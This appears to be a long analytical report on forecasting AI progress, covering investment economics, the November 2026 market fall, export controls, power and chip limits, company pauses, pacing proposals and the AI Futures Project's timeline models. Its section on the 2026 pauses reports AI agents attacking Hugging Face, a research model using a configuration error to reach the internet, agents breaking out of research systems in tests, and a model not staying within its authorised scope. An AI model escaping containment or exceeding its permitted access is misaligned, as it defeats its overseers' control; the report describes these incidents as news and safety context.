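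| Total spending | Value if each step multiplies it by 5 | Value if each step multiplies it by 20 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $100 billion | $250 billion | $1 trillion |
| $1 trillion | $1.25 trillion | $20 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $6.25 trillion | $400 trillion |

If each step multiplies value by 5, value grows exponentially with intelligence, but investors should still stop before the last step. Growth faster than exponential means the factor rises from step to step, so it must eventually pass 10. But it could start at 2 and take many steps to get there, and investors might run out of money or patience first. Altman's conclusion holds only if the factor is high enough at today's level of spending, which his third claim does not guarantee.

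Falling costs make the test easier to pass. By the estimates used earlier, cheaper hardware and better algorithms turn a 2.5-fold rise in spending into an 11-fold rise in effective compute, so value has to grow only 2.5-fold a year to keep pace with spending. By Todd's figures, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew faster than that in both 2024 and 2025. It also grew faster in 2025 than in 2024 while the ECI rose at a steady rate, as we would expect if Altman's third claim is right. If Anthropic kept growing at its third-quarter rate for a year, its revenue would still rise more than 2.5-fold.

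This supports the argument, but it covers only two years and two companies that started with small revenues, and some of the growth came from people discovering AI. The first claim is also less certain than Altman suggests when he writes that the gains seem to continue however much a company spends. The known scaling laws forecast how well a model predicts text, and nobody has tested them on models larger than those built so far.

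The weakest link is between AI's value to society and the income of the companies that build it. If AI of a given quality gets ten times cheaper each year, a seller needs ten times as much use to keep its revenue the same. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, but higher volume far outweighed this, and revenue rose by $5.4 billion in total. Competition could still pass most of the benefit on to customers, as it has in many industries, and shareholders would then not get their money back.

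### How revenue becomes capability

In Altman's argument, investment is a new decision each year. Cunningham and colleagues describe it as a loop. More capable AI brings in more revenue, the revenue buys more computing power, and the computing power makes AI more capable. The loop can run through a single company or through the whole economy, and for the economy, output takes the place of revenue. Economic growth also produces more data to train on.

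Investors who see an impressive model may buy shares in the company immediately because they expect the model to sell, so the company can pay chip makers before any customer has paid for the model.

Earlier, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration held compute fixed and asked whether AI improved research enough by itself. When revenue can buy compute, two more routes add to the total. If we leave out data, the condition becomes

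$$F_{\text{methods}} + \varepsilon_{Y,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,T} + \varepsilon_{Y,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}\,\frac{g_A}{g_R}\,s > 1$$

The first term is the strength of the research loop when compute is fixed. In the second term, $\varepsilon_{Y,C}$ is the percentage rise in revenue when capability rises by 1%, and $\varepsilon_{C,T}$ is the percentage rise in capability when training compute rises by 1%. The third term covers research compute, and s is the share of research spending that goes to compute. The other symbols keep their earlier meanings. This assumes that companies buy new compute in proportion to their revenue.

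Cunningham and colleagues do not estimate the new terms, partly because they expect the economic loops to work more slowly. The figures already given allow a rough estimate. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025 while the ECI rose about 15 points, which is 11% revenue growth per point. The estimate also assumes that staff account for a third of research costs, that AI has made them four times as productive over 16 points, and that compute raises capability as much as efficiency does.

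| Route | If better AI caused all the revenue growth | If it caused half |
|---|---|---|
| AI finds better methods | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Revenue buys training compute | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Revenue buys research compute | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Total | 1.31 | 0.75 |

In the first case, AI progress would speed up and pay for itself, while in the second it would need ever more outside money to keep its pace. Today's records can't show which case is closer to the truth, because nobody knows how much revenue would have grown with the old models. In both cases, most of the feedback comes through the economic routes, so a forecaster who considers only AI's help with research could miss most of it.

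The loop is also slow and easy to interrupt. A company has to win customers, order chips and find a building with enough electricity before it can use the new computing power. So far, AI revenue has paid for little of the compute. The four cloud companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, while Anthropic's revenue was less than $5 billion. Most of the cloud companies' money came from older businesses such as advertising and online shopping, and they were spending it in anticipation of the loop.

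### Why expectations can outrun revenue

A share is worth the profits that its owner expects to receive over many years, discounted to today. If profits start at D next year and grow forever at a rate g, the value is

$$\text{value} = \frac{D}{r - g}$$

where r is again the discount rate. A company that will earn $10 billion next year, with growth of 6% and a discount rate of 10%, is worth $250 billion. If investors lower their growth forecast to 4% and raise the discount rate to 11%, the value drops to $143 billion. That is a fall of 43%, and the company still earns its $10 billion.

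The same formula works in the other direction during a boom, when a slightly better forecast pushes up share prices and lets companies raise more money than their sales would justify. They spend it on chips, the chip makers report record revenue, and that revenue seems to confirm the forecast. Spending can grow this way for years without much income from final customers.

Investment can stop much faster than it grew. If a company spends $50 billion a year, with $20 billion from customers and $30 billion from investors, it must cut spending by 60% at once when investors withdraw. Even if its sales rise by half the following year, it can spend only $30 billion. Each lender also has to guess whether others will lend later, because a company that cannot renew its loans cannot repay the earlier ones. This gives lenders a reason to withdraw as soon as they expect others to do so.

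### The telecoms boom

This happened to the telecommunications industry around 2000. Companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre, and many believed that internet traffic was doubling about every hundred days, when it was doubling about once a year. Such a difference compounds, as it does with AI doubling times. Over three years, the first rate gives growth of nearly 2,000-fold and the second gives eightfold.

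Equipment makers such as Lucent made some of their sales by lending customers the money to buy their products. When outside lenders stopped refinancing the weaker companies, orders collapsed and the suppliers lost the money they had lent. WorldCom, one of the largest network operators, went bankrupt in 2002. Internet traffic kept growing throughout, even though many of the investments failed.

JM Financial compares the AI boom with this episode because suppliers are again financing their customers. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, held stakes worth $47.9 billion in private companies and had guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's data-centre leases. If OpenAI could not pay, Nvidia would have to, probably while its own sales were falling.

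There is a good argument that AI is different, because customers are using the new computing capacity, whereas much of the fibre lay idle. Nicholas Mersch, an analyst quoted in Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026), makes this point, and Anthropic's need to buy capacity at short notice and high prices supports it. Strong use today makes a bust less likely in the next year, but it is weaker evidence about whether customers will later need ten times as much capacity, which is what companies are now paying for.

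A bust might also do more lasting damage to AI than the dot-com bust did to the internet. Fibre remained useful for decades, so cheap capacity was available when demand caught up. AI chips fall behind newer ones within a few years, although the buildings and power connections last longer.

### The market fall of November 2026

Share prices in AI companies fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq-100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, reached a record in early October. On 5 November, after the Democratic Party won the US midterm elections, it was at one point on course to lose more than $2 trillion in a day, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Investors feared that the new Congress would slow the building of data centres. On 25 November the index was briefly 20% below its record, and it ended the month about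 17% below it, according to The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (2026).

Chip makers' shares fell much further. The main US chip index had lost 40% from its peak by late November, according to JM Financial, while the S&P 500 had lost 8%. Yet Nvidia's revenue had doubled to $115.8 billion, and analysts were still raising their profit forecasts for TSMC, which makes most advanced chips. JM Financial concludes that investors had changed their minds about interest rates, political permission to build, and the quality of the loans behind the buildings. Under the formula above, modest changes of this kind can cut a share price by 40% even while profits rise.

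Anthropic's share price shows how unsettled investors' opinions were. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, gave an expected price of $70 to $78. The company sold the shares for $83 the next day. Trading opened at $111.50 on the 19th, and on the 25th the price touched $73.85, 34% below the opening price. No new accounts had come out to explain the fall, which happened because investors were revising their guesses about profits many years away.

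Borrowing costs affect spending more directly than share prices do, and they rose most for the neoclouds, smaller companies that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out. CNA reports that bonds of CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, yielded almost 18%. At a discount rate of 18%, the hypothetical project at the start of this section would need an 11% chance of success instead of 8%, which rules out many projects that looked worthwhile in September. The price of insuring Oracle's and Alphabet's debt against default also reached records, though both companies had far more income to rely on than the neoclouds.

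The weakest borrowers will probably cut back first, and OpenAI's funding may already show some effects. JM Financial describes the company's November round as smaller and cheaper than before. But finished data centres will keep running, and companies will complete many of those under construction. UBS analysts estimated that possible construction pauses put about 30% of new US capacity at risk in 2028. A fall in investment that began in November 2026 would therefore have little effect on the models of 2027.

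### How long spending can grow at this rate

Even if investors stayed confident, spending could not grow at the 2026 rate for long. The table shows how the $725 billion planned for 2026 would grow at that rate, 77% a year, and at the 28% that JM Financial projects for 2027.

| Year | Growth of 77% a year | Growth of 28% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | $0.7 trillion |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | $0.9 trillion |
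| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| 2029 | $4.0 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | $1.9 trillion |

The United States produces roughly $30 trillion of goods and services a year. If four companies invested $7.1 trillion, that would equal almost a quarter of the country's annual output, unless AI had made the economy much larger by then.

They would also need enormous profits. If the equipment lasts five years and investors want 10% a year, the $725 billion spent in 2026 has to bring in about $190 billion a year after running costs. The spending of 2030 alone would have to bring in $1.9 trillion a year. Anthropic and OpenAI together had annualized revenue of about $138 billion in autumn 2026, before costs, if the report about OpenAI is right. The gap is smaller than it looks because the cloud companies also earn money by using AI in their own products and renting computers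 to others. But it would still have to close very quickly.

Spending could therefore keep growing by 77% a year until 2030 only if AI were already transforming the economy, so a forecast that combined such growth with ordinary economic growth would be inconsistent. The companies could probably fund growth of 28% a year, but growth in compute would then slow well before the end of the decade.

### What slower compute growth would delay

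The earlier estimate of a spending freeze's effect assumed that algorithmic efficiency would keep tripling each year. If researchers depend on new hardware to find better algorithms, a freeze would slow those efficiency gains too.

Whitfill and colleagues examine that possibility in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, spending on compute also produces algorithmic progress, so the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute. They use OpenAI's projections, in which its compute grows more slowly than in the past. In one result, AI reaches an 80% time horizon of one month seven years later than it would if the past trend simply continued. The model assumes that AI cannot improve itself without new compute.

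The next table applies both assumptions to more recent figures. It starts from Naam's benchmark estimate for OpenAI, an 80% horizon of 8.8 hours, and gives the time until that horizon reaches one working month. It assumes that computing gets 1.5 times cheaper each year and that training compute follows total spending.

| Growth in spending | Efficiency keeps tripling each year | Efficiency slows with compute |
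|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year, as in the past | 1.4 years | 1.4 years |
| 28% a year | 2.0 years | 2.9 years |
| None | 2.3 years | 4.6 years |

Slower spending growth would delay this fairly near milestone by seven months to a year and a half, and a complete freeze would delay it by one to three years. The delay is longer for more distant milestones. With Naam's figure of 16 minutes for real tasks as the starting point, the wait for the same horizon would grow from 3.1 years to 6.3 if spending grew by 28% a year and efficiency gains slowed with it, and to about ten years if spending did not grow.

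Companies could reduce the early effects by giving a larger share of their computers to their biggest training runs, leaving less for customers or experiments. But laboratories that also had to cut staff would lose some of the research assumed in both columns.

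## Governments, deliberate slowdowns and physical limits

To turn money into computing power, AI companies need chips, electricity and permission to build. Governments can make each of these easier or harder to get, and both governments and companies can decide to slow AI progress. These decisions are hard to predict from past growth in AI capability, so a trend line leaves out the uncertainty they add.

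### What a government gets for its money

A government receives only part of an AI company's profit, as tax, but it also cares about military strength, its rank among states and the danger of a rival getting ahead. The hypothetical project from the previous section costs $100 billion and may pay $2 trillion in five years. A company with a discount rate of 10% needs an 8% chance of success to break even. A government with a discount rate of 3% that would collect $500 billion of the payoff in tax needs a 23% chance if it cares only about tax. If it also values staying ahead of a rival at $3 trillion, it needs only a 3% chance.

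Nobody can observe that $3 trillion, and an election, an intelligence report or a serious accident can change it within weeks. This makes government support harder to extrapolate than a company's sales.

A government can also raise its country's rank in AI by holding a rival back, even if its own country's AI doesn't improve. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains the US president's position mainly by rivalry with China. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump said whoever wins with AI wins.

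Security concerns can also lead a government to restrict its own companies, even when it wants them to build powerful models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes how the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. The same month, reports emerged that Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations.

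### Money announced and money spent

The large sums that governments announce are mostly targets, or money they will pay over many years.

| Government | Announcement | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $39 billion for chip factories (2022) | Grants that companies receive as they meet milestones |
| China | 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, for a third state chip fund (2024) | Capital that the fund's shareholders pay in over several years |
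| European Union | €200 billion for AI (2025) | A target, with about €50 billion of public money and the rest from companies |
| United Arab Emirates | A 5-gigawatt AI campus (2025) | The planned final size; the first phase was 0.2 gigawatts |

Such money can arrive slowly. Intel's main award under the US programme was worth up to $7.9 billion, but the company had received only $2.2 billion by August 2025, three years after Congress passed the law. The government then took Intel shares in exchange for the unpaid part. The best-known American announcement, the $500 billion Stargate project that Trump presented at the White House in January 2025, was a plan for private spending.

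Together, the American grants and the Chinese fund equal about 12% of what four US cloud companies planned to spend in 2026 alone, and both are spread over years. Tax credits, cheap land and government contracts add to that support. Even so, governments affect the pace of AI more by deciding who may buy chips and where companies may build than by paying for computers.

### How export controls move computing power

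Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sells certain goods abroad. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule under which data-centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a licence to supply customers there with advanced American AI chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in other countries' data centres.

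As long as chip makers can sell everything they make, such a rule changes who gets the chips more than how many are made. Suppose US companies have 70 of the world's 100 units of AI computing and Chinese companies have 15. If a rule moves 5 units from Chinese companies to US ones, the US companies have 7% more and the Chinese companies have a third less. At the earlier rate of about 14 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for each tenfold increase in effective compute, the Chinese companies lose 2.5 points. At the recent pace of progress, that loss equals about two months, while the US companies gain about ten days.

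Restrictions on China's access to American chips change forecasts of the best Chinese model but have little effect on forecasts of the world's best model. Over ten years, even the effect on Chinese models is uncertain, because Chinese chip makers gain customers who can no longer buy American chips.

The rules also change often. The United States blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and agreed in December to sales of the more powerful H200. The November 2026 rule followed an alleged espionage scandal involving Nvidia, which encouraged members of Congress who want stricter controls. A forecaster in early 2025 could not have predicted any of these dates from data on chips.

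*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports three bills to tighten export controls. Amodei argues that the United States is far enough ahead, and has enough other ways to restrain China, that it can be somewhat cautious. On this view, export controls make a deliberate slowdown in the United States more likely, although supporters usually defend them as a way to win the AI race.

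### Electricity, chips and buildings

Nvidia estimated in 2025 that an AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt of power it can use. At $50 billion, the $725 billion that the four cloud companies planned to spend in 2026 would pay for about 15 gigawatts if all of it went into AI data centres. If spending grew 28% a year, the capacity added each year would reach 39 gigawatts by 2030. At 77% growth, it would reach 142 gigawatts. If those 142 gigawatts were all in the United States and ran constantly, they would raise the country's electricity use by nearly 30% in one year.

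Price rarely stops an AI company from getting electricity. A gigawatt running all year at $60 per megawatt-hour costs about $530 million, while the data centre that uses it must earn about $13 billion a year to pay back its cost over five years at 10% interest. Doubling the price of electricity would add only about 4% to the total annual cost, so AI companies can outbid most other users or pay for their own generators.

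Lead times are hard to shorten by spending more money. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical US power project completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years from its request for a grid connection to the start of operation. The table gives rough lead times from the mid-2020s.

| Input | Time to add supply | What high prices bring sooner | Effect over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
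| Grid power | 3 to 7 years | Gas turbines, engines and batteries on site | Delay |
| Advanced chips | 2 to 4 years for a factory | Capacity that phone and PC makers give up | Delay, and a limit on yearly growth |
| AI memory | 2 to 3 years for a factory | Production lines that switch from ordinary memory | Delay |
| Buildings | 1 to 2 years | Converted factories and prefabricated parts | Delay, unless authorities refuse permission |

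Over a single year, each of these can cap growth, because a factory that nobody has started can't be finished in that time, however much buyers pay. Over ten years, suppliers have time to build factories and power stations, if they believe the demand will last.

Memory makers have reason to doubt that high demand will last. They expanded when prices were high and then lost billions of dollars in 2023 when prices fell, so they may wait for firm contracts before building again. In the meantime they can move production from ordinary memory to the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. But high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much factory capacity as the same amount of ordinary memory, so each unit gained means about three fewer units for phones and computers, which raises prices for everyone.

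Switching existing capacity to AI can also hide a shortage until shortly before it arrives. Suppose AI uses 20% of the world's advanced chip production, demand for AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year, and total production grows 20% a year. AI uses 42% of production after one year and 87% after two. In the third year, demand reaches almost twice what all the factories can make. From then on, AI chip production can grow only as fast as total production.

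This would slow progress but not stop it. If AI chip production grew 20% a year, instead of spending growing 2.5-fold, and the other trends continued, the ECI would rise by about 10 points a year instead of 15. A forecaster who extended the first two years of the example would expect the faster rate to last, because the shortage appears only when there is no more chip production left to switch to AI.

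Construction depends more on politics than the other inputs do, because local authorities can refuse permits or grid connections. By paying more, developers can hire more electricians, but they cannot get a permit that voters oppose.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies also slowed themselves down in 2026. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported. The company had found that its agents were behind the July attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In September one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It restarted on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, according to the company, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

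OpenAI used those days to have AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and the agents found several ways to do it. OpenAI fixed these flaws before resuming training. The safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research separately found other weaknesses and had not verified all of OpenAI's repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

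Reuters also reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. By early December, Mowshowitz was reviewing its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as the latest leading model, so customers waited only weeks for a better model.

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company wanted to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend), and no security incident forced the delay. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow. But its smaller-scale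 research continued and will make up part of the lost time, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026).

The table converts the pauses into progress at 15 ECI points a year, as if all progress had stopped.

| Step | Length | Most progress it could cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | 2 weeks | 0.6 points |
| OpenAI, September | 11 days | 0.5 points |
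| Anthropic, November to January | at least 6 weeks | 1.7 points |

If time horizons double every four months, a six-week delay would leave them about 21% lower than otherwise. METR's interval for a single model's time horizon can span a factor of four, so nobody could detect such a delay in the trend data.

Outsiders can't easily check deliberate slowdowns. As Tech Trenches points out, only Anthropic knew the original start date and only Anthropic will decide when its security is good enough. But the company had already told investors in its October prospectus that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real. Anthropic still kept releasing products, including new versions of its two most capable models on 9 November, four days after ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown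 calls, group says* (2026) reported METR's finding of a doubled pace.

### Proposals to pace the frontier

Amodei argued for slowing AI development in two essays. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work could not keep up. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents like those in the Hugging Face attack could take over much of the internet. He thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. By 2026, he thought "an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

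Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and that companies and democratic governments agree on limits to the pace of AI development, then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit evaluators. The law would also limit the use of AI to improve AI and the overall pace at the frontier. Amodei still called a full stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

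The most concrete limit is a waiting period before companies use a much more capable model to develop its successor. Amodei wants a law that sets this period at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will start with 14 days, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the period could grow. Safety and security research is exempt, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies.

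Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that a 14-day wait for each model generation is far too short. He supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations to reach a dangerous level. Six 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks, far less than the year or two Amodei wanted in September, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

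A waiting period matters more if AI improvement speeds up. In the growth models discussed earlier, progress can become infinite in a finite time only if the time between generations shrinks towards zero. If every generation needed the newest model's help, a 90-day wait would allow at most four generations a year, and a 14-day wait would allow 26. The rule would hardly affect a company that releases a major model every six months, but if companies obeyed it, the most extreme forecasts could not come true.

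OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, proposes a different kind of limit. Companies could pass certain capability thresholds only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text, and the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI argues for shared rules on the grounds that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

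Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI's plan relies on agreement among companies and does not specify the first threshold, who would verify compliance or any penalty. OpenAI's chief scientist has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make its models much more capable without crossing a perplexity threshold.

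Before these proposals, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the world might agree to limit capability growth in leading models to a certain rate per year. Capability would then follow a straight line whose slope negotiators had chosen. Under thresholds, it would stay flat until companies satisfied the conditions, then rise again. Forecasters could not estimate either pattern from models released before the agreement.

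### Washington's refusal and how long it might last

Trump rejected the September call within two days. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*). Garekar judged in September that major safety legislation was unlikely before a serious incident, because Congress was divided.

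Reports differ on his position at the Asia-Pacific summit on 19 November. Business Standard quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) quotes the same sentence with "globalist regulation". The first position would rule out most of Amodei's law, but the second would leave room for an American one.

His administration has taken some limited steps, none of which restricts how fast companies may improve their models. It set up a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and agreed on a voluntary accord with AI companies that, according to Amodei, supports measures similar to his outside evaluators. The head of its new Super Intelligence Force is responsible for planning responses to AI-enabled threats, according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. The United States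 and nine partner countries also signed a declaration on 15 November about protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, according to Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'*.

Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override a president's veto, so a binding federal slowdown before January 2029 would require Trump to change his mind or an unusually large majority to vote for it. A serious accident could bring about either. States may act sooner, and Lotz notes that they have led AI regulation so far. A forecast for 2027 can reasonably assume that current federal policy will continue, but that assumption is weaker for the end of 2036, after three more presidential elections.

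### Forecasts that change their own subject

Forecasts of AI change what happens because people react to them. Amodei's warning about AI agents taking over the internet is meant to prevent that outcome. If companies slow down and improve their security, and no takeover occurs, the warning will look wrong even if it was correct when he made it.

For this reason, many published dates come with a condition. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Two of its forecasters left out this condition in their own posts, which Mowshowitz quotes. Eli Lifland wrote that his median had moved from about 2030 to 2027, and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion "will be happening in 2027 after all". The project also used the forecast to argue for an industry-wide pause, which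 would be the kind of slowdown the forecast assumes won't happen.

Leaving out the condition can turn a likely event into an unlikely one. Suppose the chance of such an AI by the end of 2027 is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 30%. The overall chance is then

$$0.7 \times 60\% + 0.3 \times 10\% = 45\%$$

A reader who sees only "60% by 2027" may assume the estimate already accounts for a slowdown. An investor would then overrate the chance of a quick payoff, and a government might conclude that it cannot change the date.

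A different problem with an unconditional forecast is that publishing it may change the chance of a slowdown. Suppose the chance of a slowdown is always half the published chance of the AI arriving. If forecasters publish 60%, the chance of a slowdown is 30% and the true chance of arrival is 45%. If they then publish 45%, people worry less and the true chance rises to about 49%. Only a forecast of 48% stays correct after people have read it.

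A forecast of fast AI progress helps to make itself true if it attracts investment, and a forecast of slow progress can do the same if it persuades investors to withhold their money. We cannot tell from data on past models which forecast investors will believe.

A vaguely defined condition also makes a forecast harder to judge afterwards. If no superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, someone will have to decide whether delays of 11 days or six weeks counted as a substantial slowdown. The AI Futures Project could avoid this by stating now how long the leading companies would have to stop training before its forecast no longer applied.

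## Forecasting models, expert surveys and their track record

The AI Futures Project forecasts with a simulation that combines trends in AI ability, AI's help with research and growth in computing power. In expert surveys, respondents usually give a date and can reason however they like. In 2026 the two approaches produced dates about twenty years apart for AI that can do nearly all skilled mental work.

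### How the AI Futures Project's model works

In each simulation run in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), effective compute grows as companies add chips and researchers improve algorithms. AI then takes over more coding tasks, which speeds up research and makes effective compute grow faster. The model divides this process into three stages: automating coding, automating research taste, and the intelligence explosion.

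The first stage ends when a leading AI company has an automated coder, meaning that it would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. Nobody knows how much effective compute that takes, so the forecasters infer it from something they can measure today, which they call an anchor. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) use three anchors in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and each forecaster decides how to weight them.

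The original anchor is METR's time horizon. The forecasters estimate the horizon an automated coder would have and calculate when the trend will reach it. They admit that the right horizon is unclear and that perhaps no finite horizon would be long enough. People also disagree strongly about how much the trend will speed up.

Their favourite anchor is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. A factor of 1 means that AI adds nothing, so the gain is the uplift minus 1, and in the simplest version this gain grows exponentially:

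$$u(t) = 1 + (u_0 - 1)\,2^{t/T}$$

Here u₀ is today's uplift and T is the doubling time of the gain. Kokotajlo's central values in August 2026 were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. With these values, the gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows how the date changes with each value.

| Change to Kokotajlo's values | Automated coder arrives |
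|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |
| Today's uplift is 1.04 | about May 2030 |

The shorter doubling time comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, after a correction for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo takes the 1.04 figure from METR's second programmer trial, which probably understated the benefit, and treats it as a rough lower bound. People who accept the same growth rate can therefore differ by two years on the date if they disagree about how useful AI is today.

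The third anchor is the revenue of the leading AI developer, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The forecasters guess how much revenue a company with an automated coder would have. They expect revenue growth to slow to between five- and sevenfold a year, so a guess that is ten times too low makes their forecast date 14 to 17 months too early.

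In the second stage, AI improves at research taste, which means choosing worthwhile experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. The forecasters use their judgement to estimate how fast taste improves with effective compute. Lifland's central value is 2.3 on the model's scale, Halstead's is 2.69 and Kokotajlo's is 3. When taste and coding together are good enough, the simulation reaches a superhuman AI researcher. The third stage simulates how quickly such researchers improve AI further. In August the forecasters added the time a company needs to train a new model before a better algorithm is useful, which slowed this stage somewhat.

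The forecasters give each input a range of values and run the simulation many times with values drawn from those ranges, which produces a spread of dates. Each forecaster then adjusts the result by hand. Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, mainly to allow for problems nobody has thought of. Lifland also moves his dates later, because the model may contain mistakes and AI companies may run short of useful data. He has some evidence from an earlier forecast that adjusting helps. The project's 2025 model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than an automated coder. He chose 2030 instead, and now thinks that was the better forecast.

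With Kokotajlo's values, all three anchors gave nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than three separate measurements would be, because all three anchors use the same projection of effective compute. Kokotajlo also chose the values by judgement, and the authors acknowledge that they may have favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

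### Nineteen months of revisions

In April 2025, the project published *AI 2027*, a scenario describing an intelligence explosion in 2027, which was earlier than most of the team expected even then. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, and his co-authors' medians ranged from the late 2020s to the early 2030s.

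The table keeps the milestones apart, because the project has changed which one it reports.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | – |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
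| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | about the end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In December 2025, the forecasters' new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes much of the change to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding.

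In April 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier, mainly because of METR's measurements. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% horizon he required of an automated coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

A simple exponential projection shows how much each change matters. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about one hour. Reaching three working years from there takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old rate, while reaching one working year takes 11 doublings, or 44 months at the new rate. The date moves about two years closer, and roughly three-quarters of that shift comes from the shorter doubling time. The full model's forecast moved less, partly because it already included accelerating growth.

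Lifland's August revision was small and came with the two new anchors and several changes to the model. The forecasters also stated for the first time that their dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. Some had already assumed this and others had not thought much about it, so the older dates in the table may not all rest on the same assumption.

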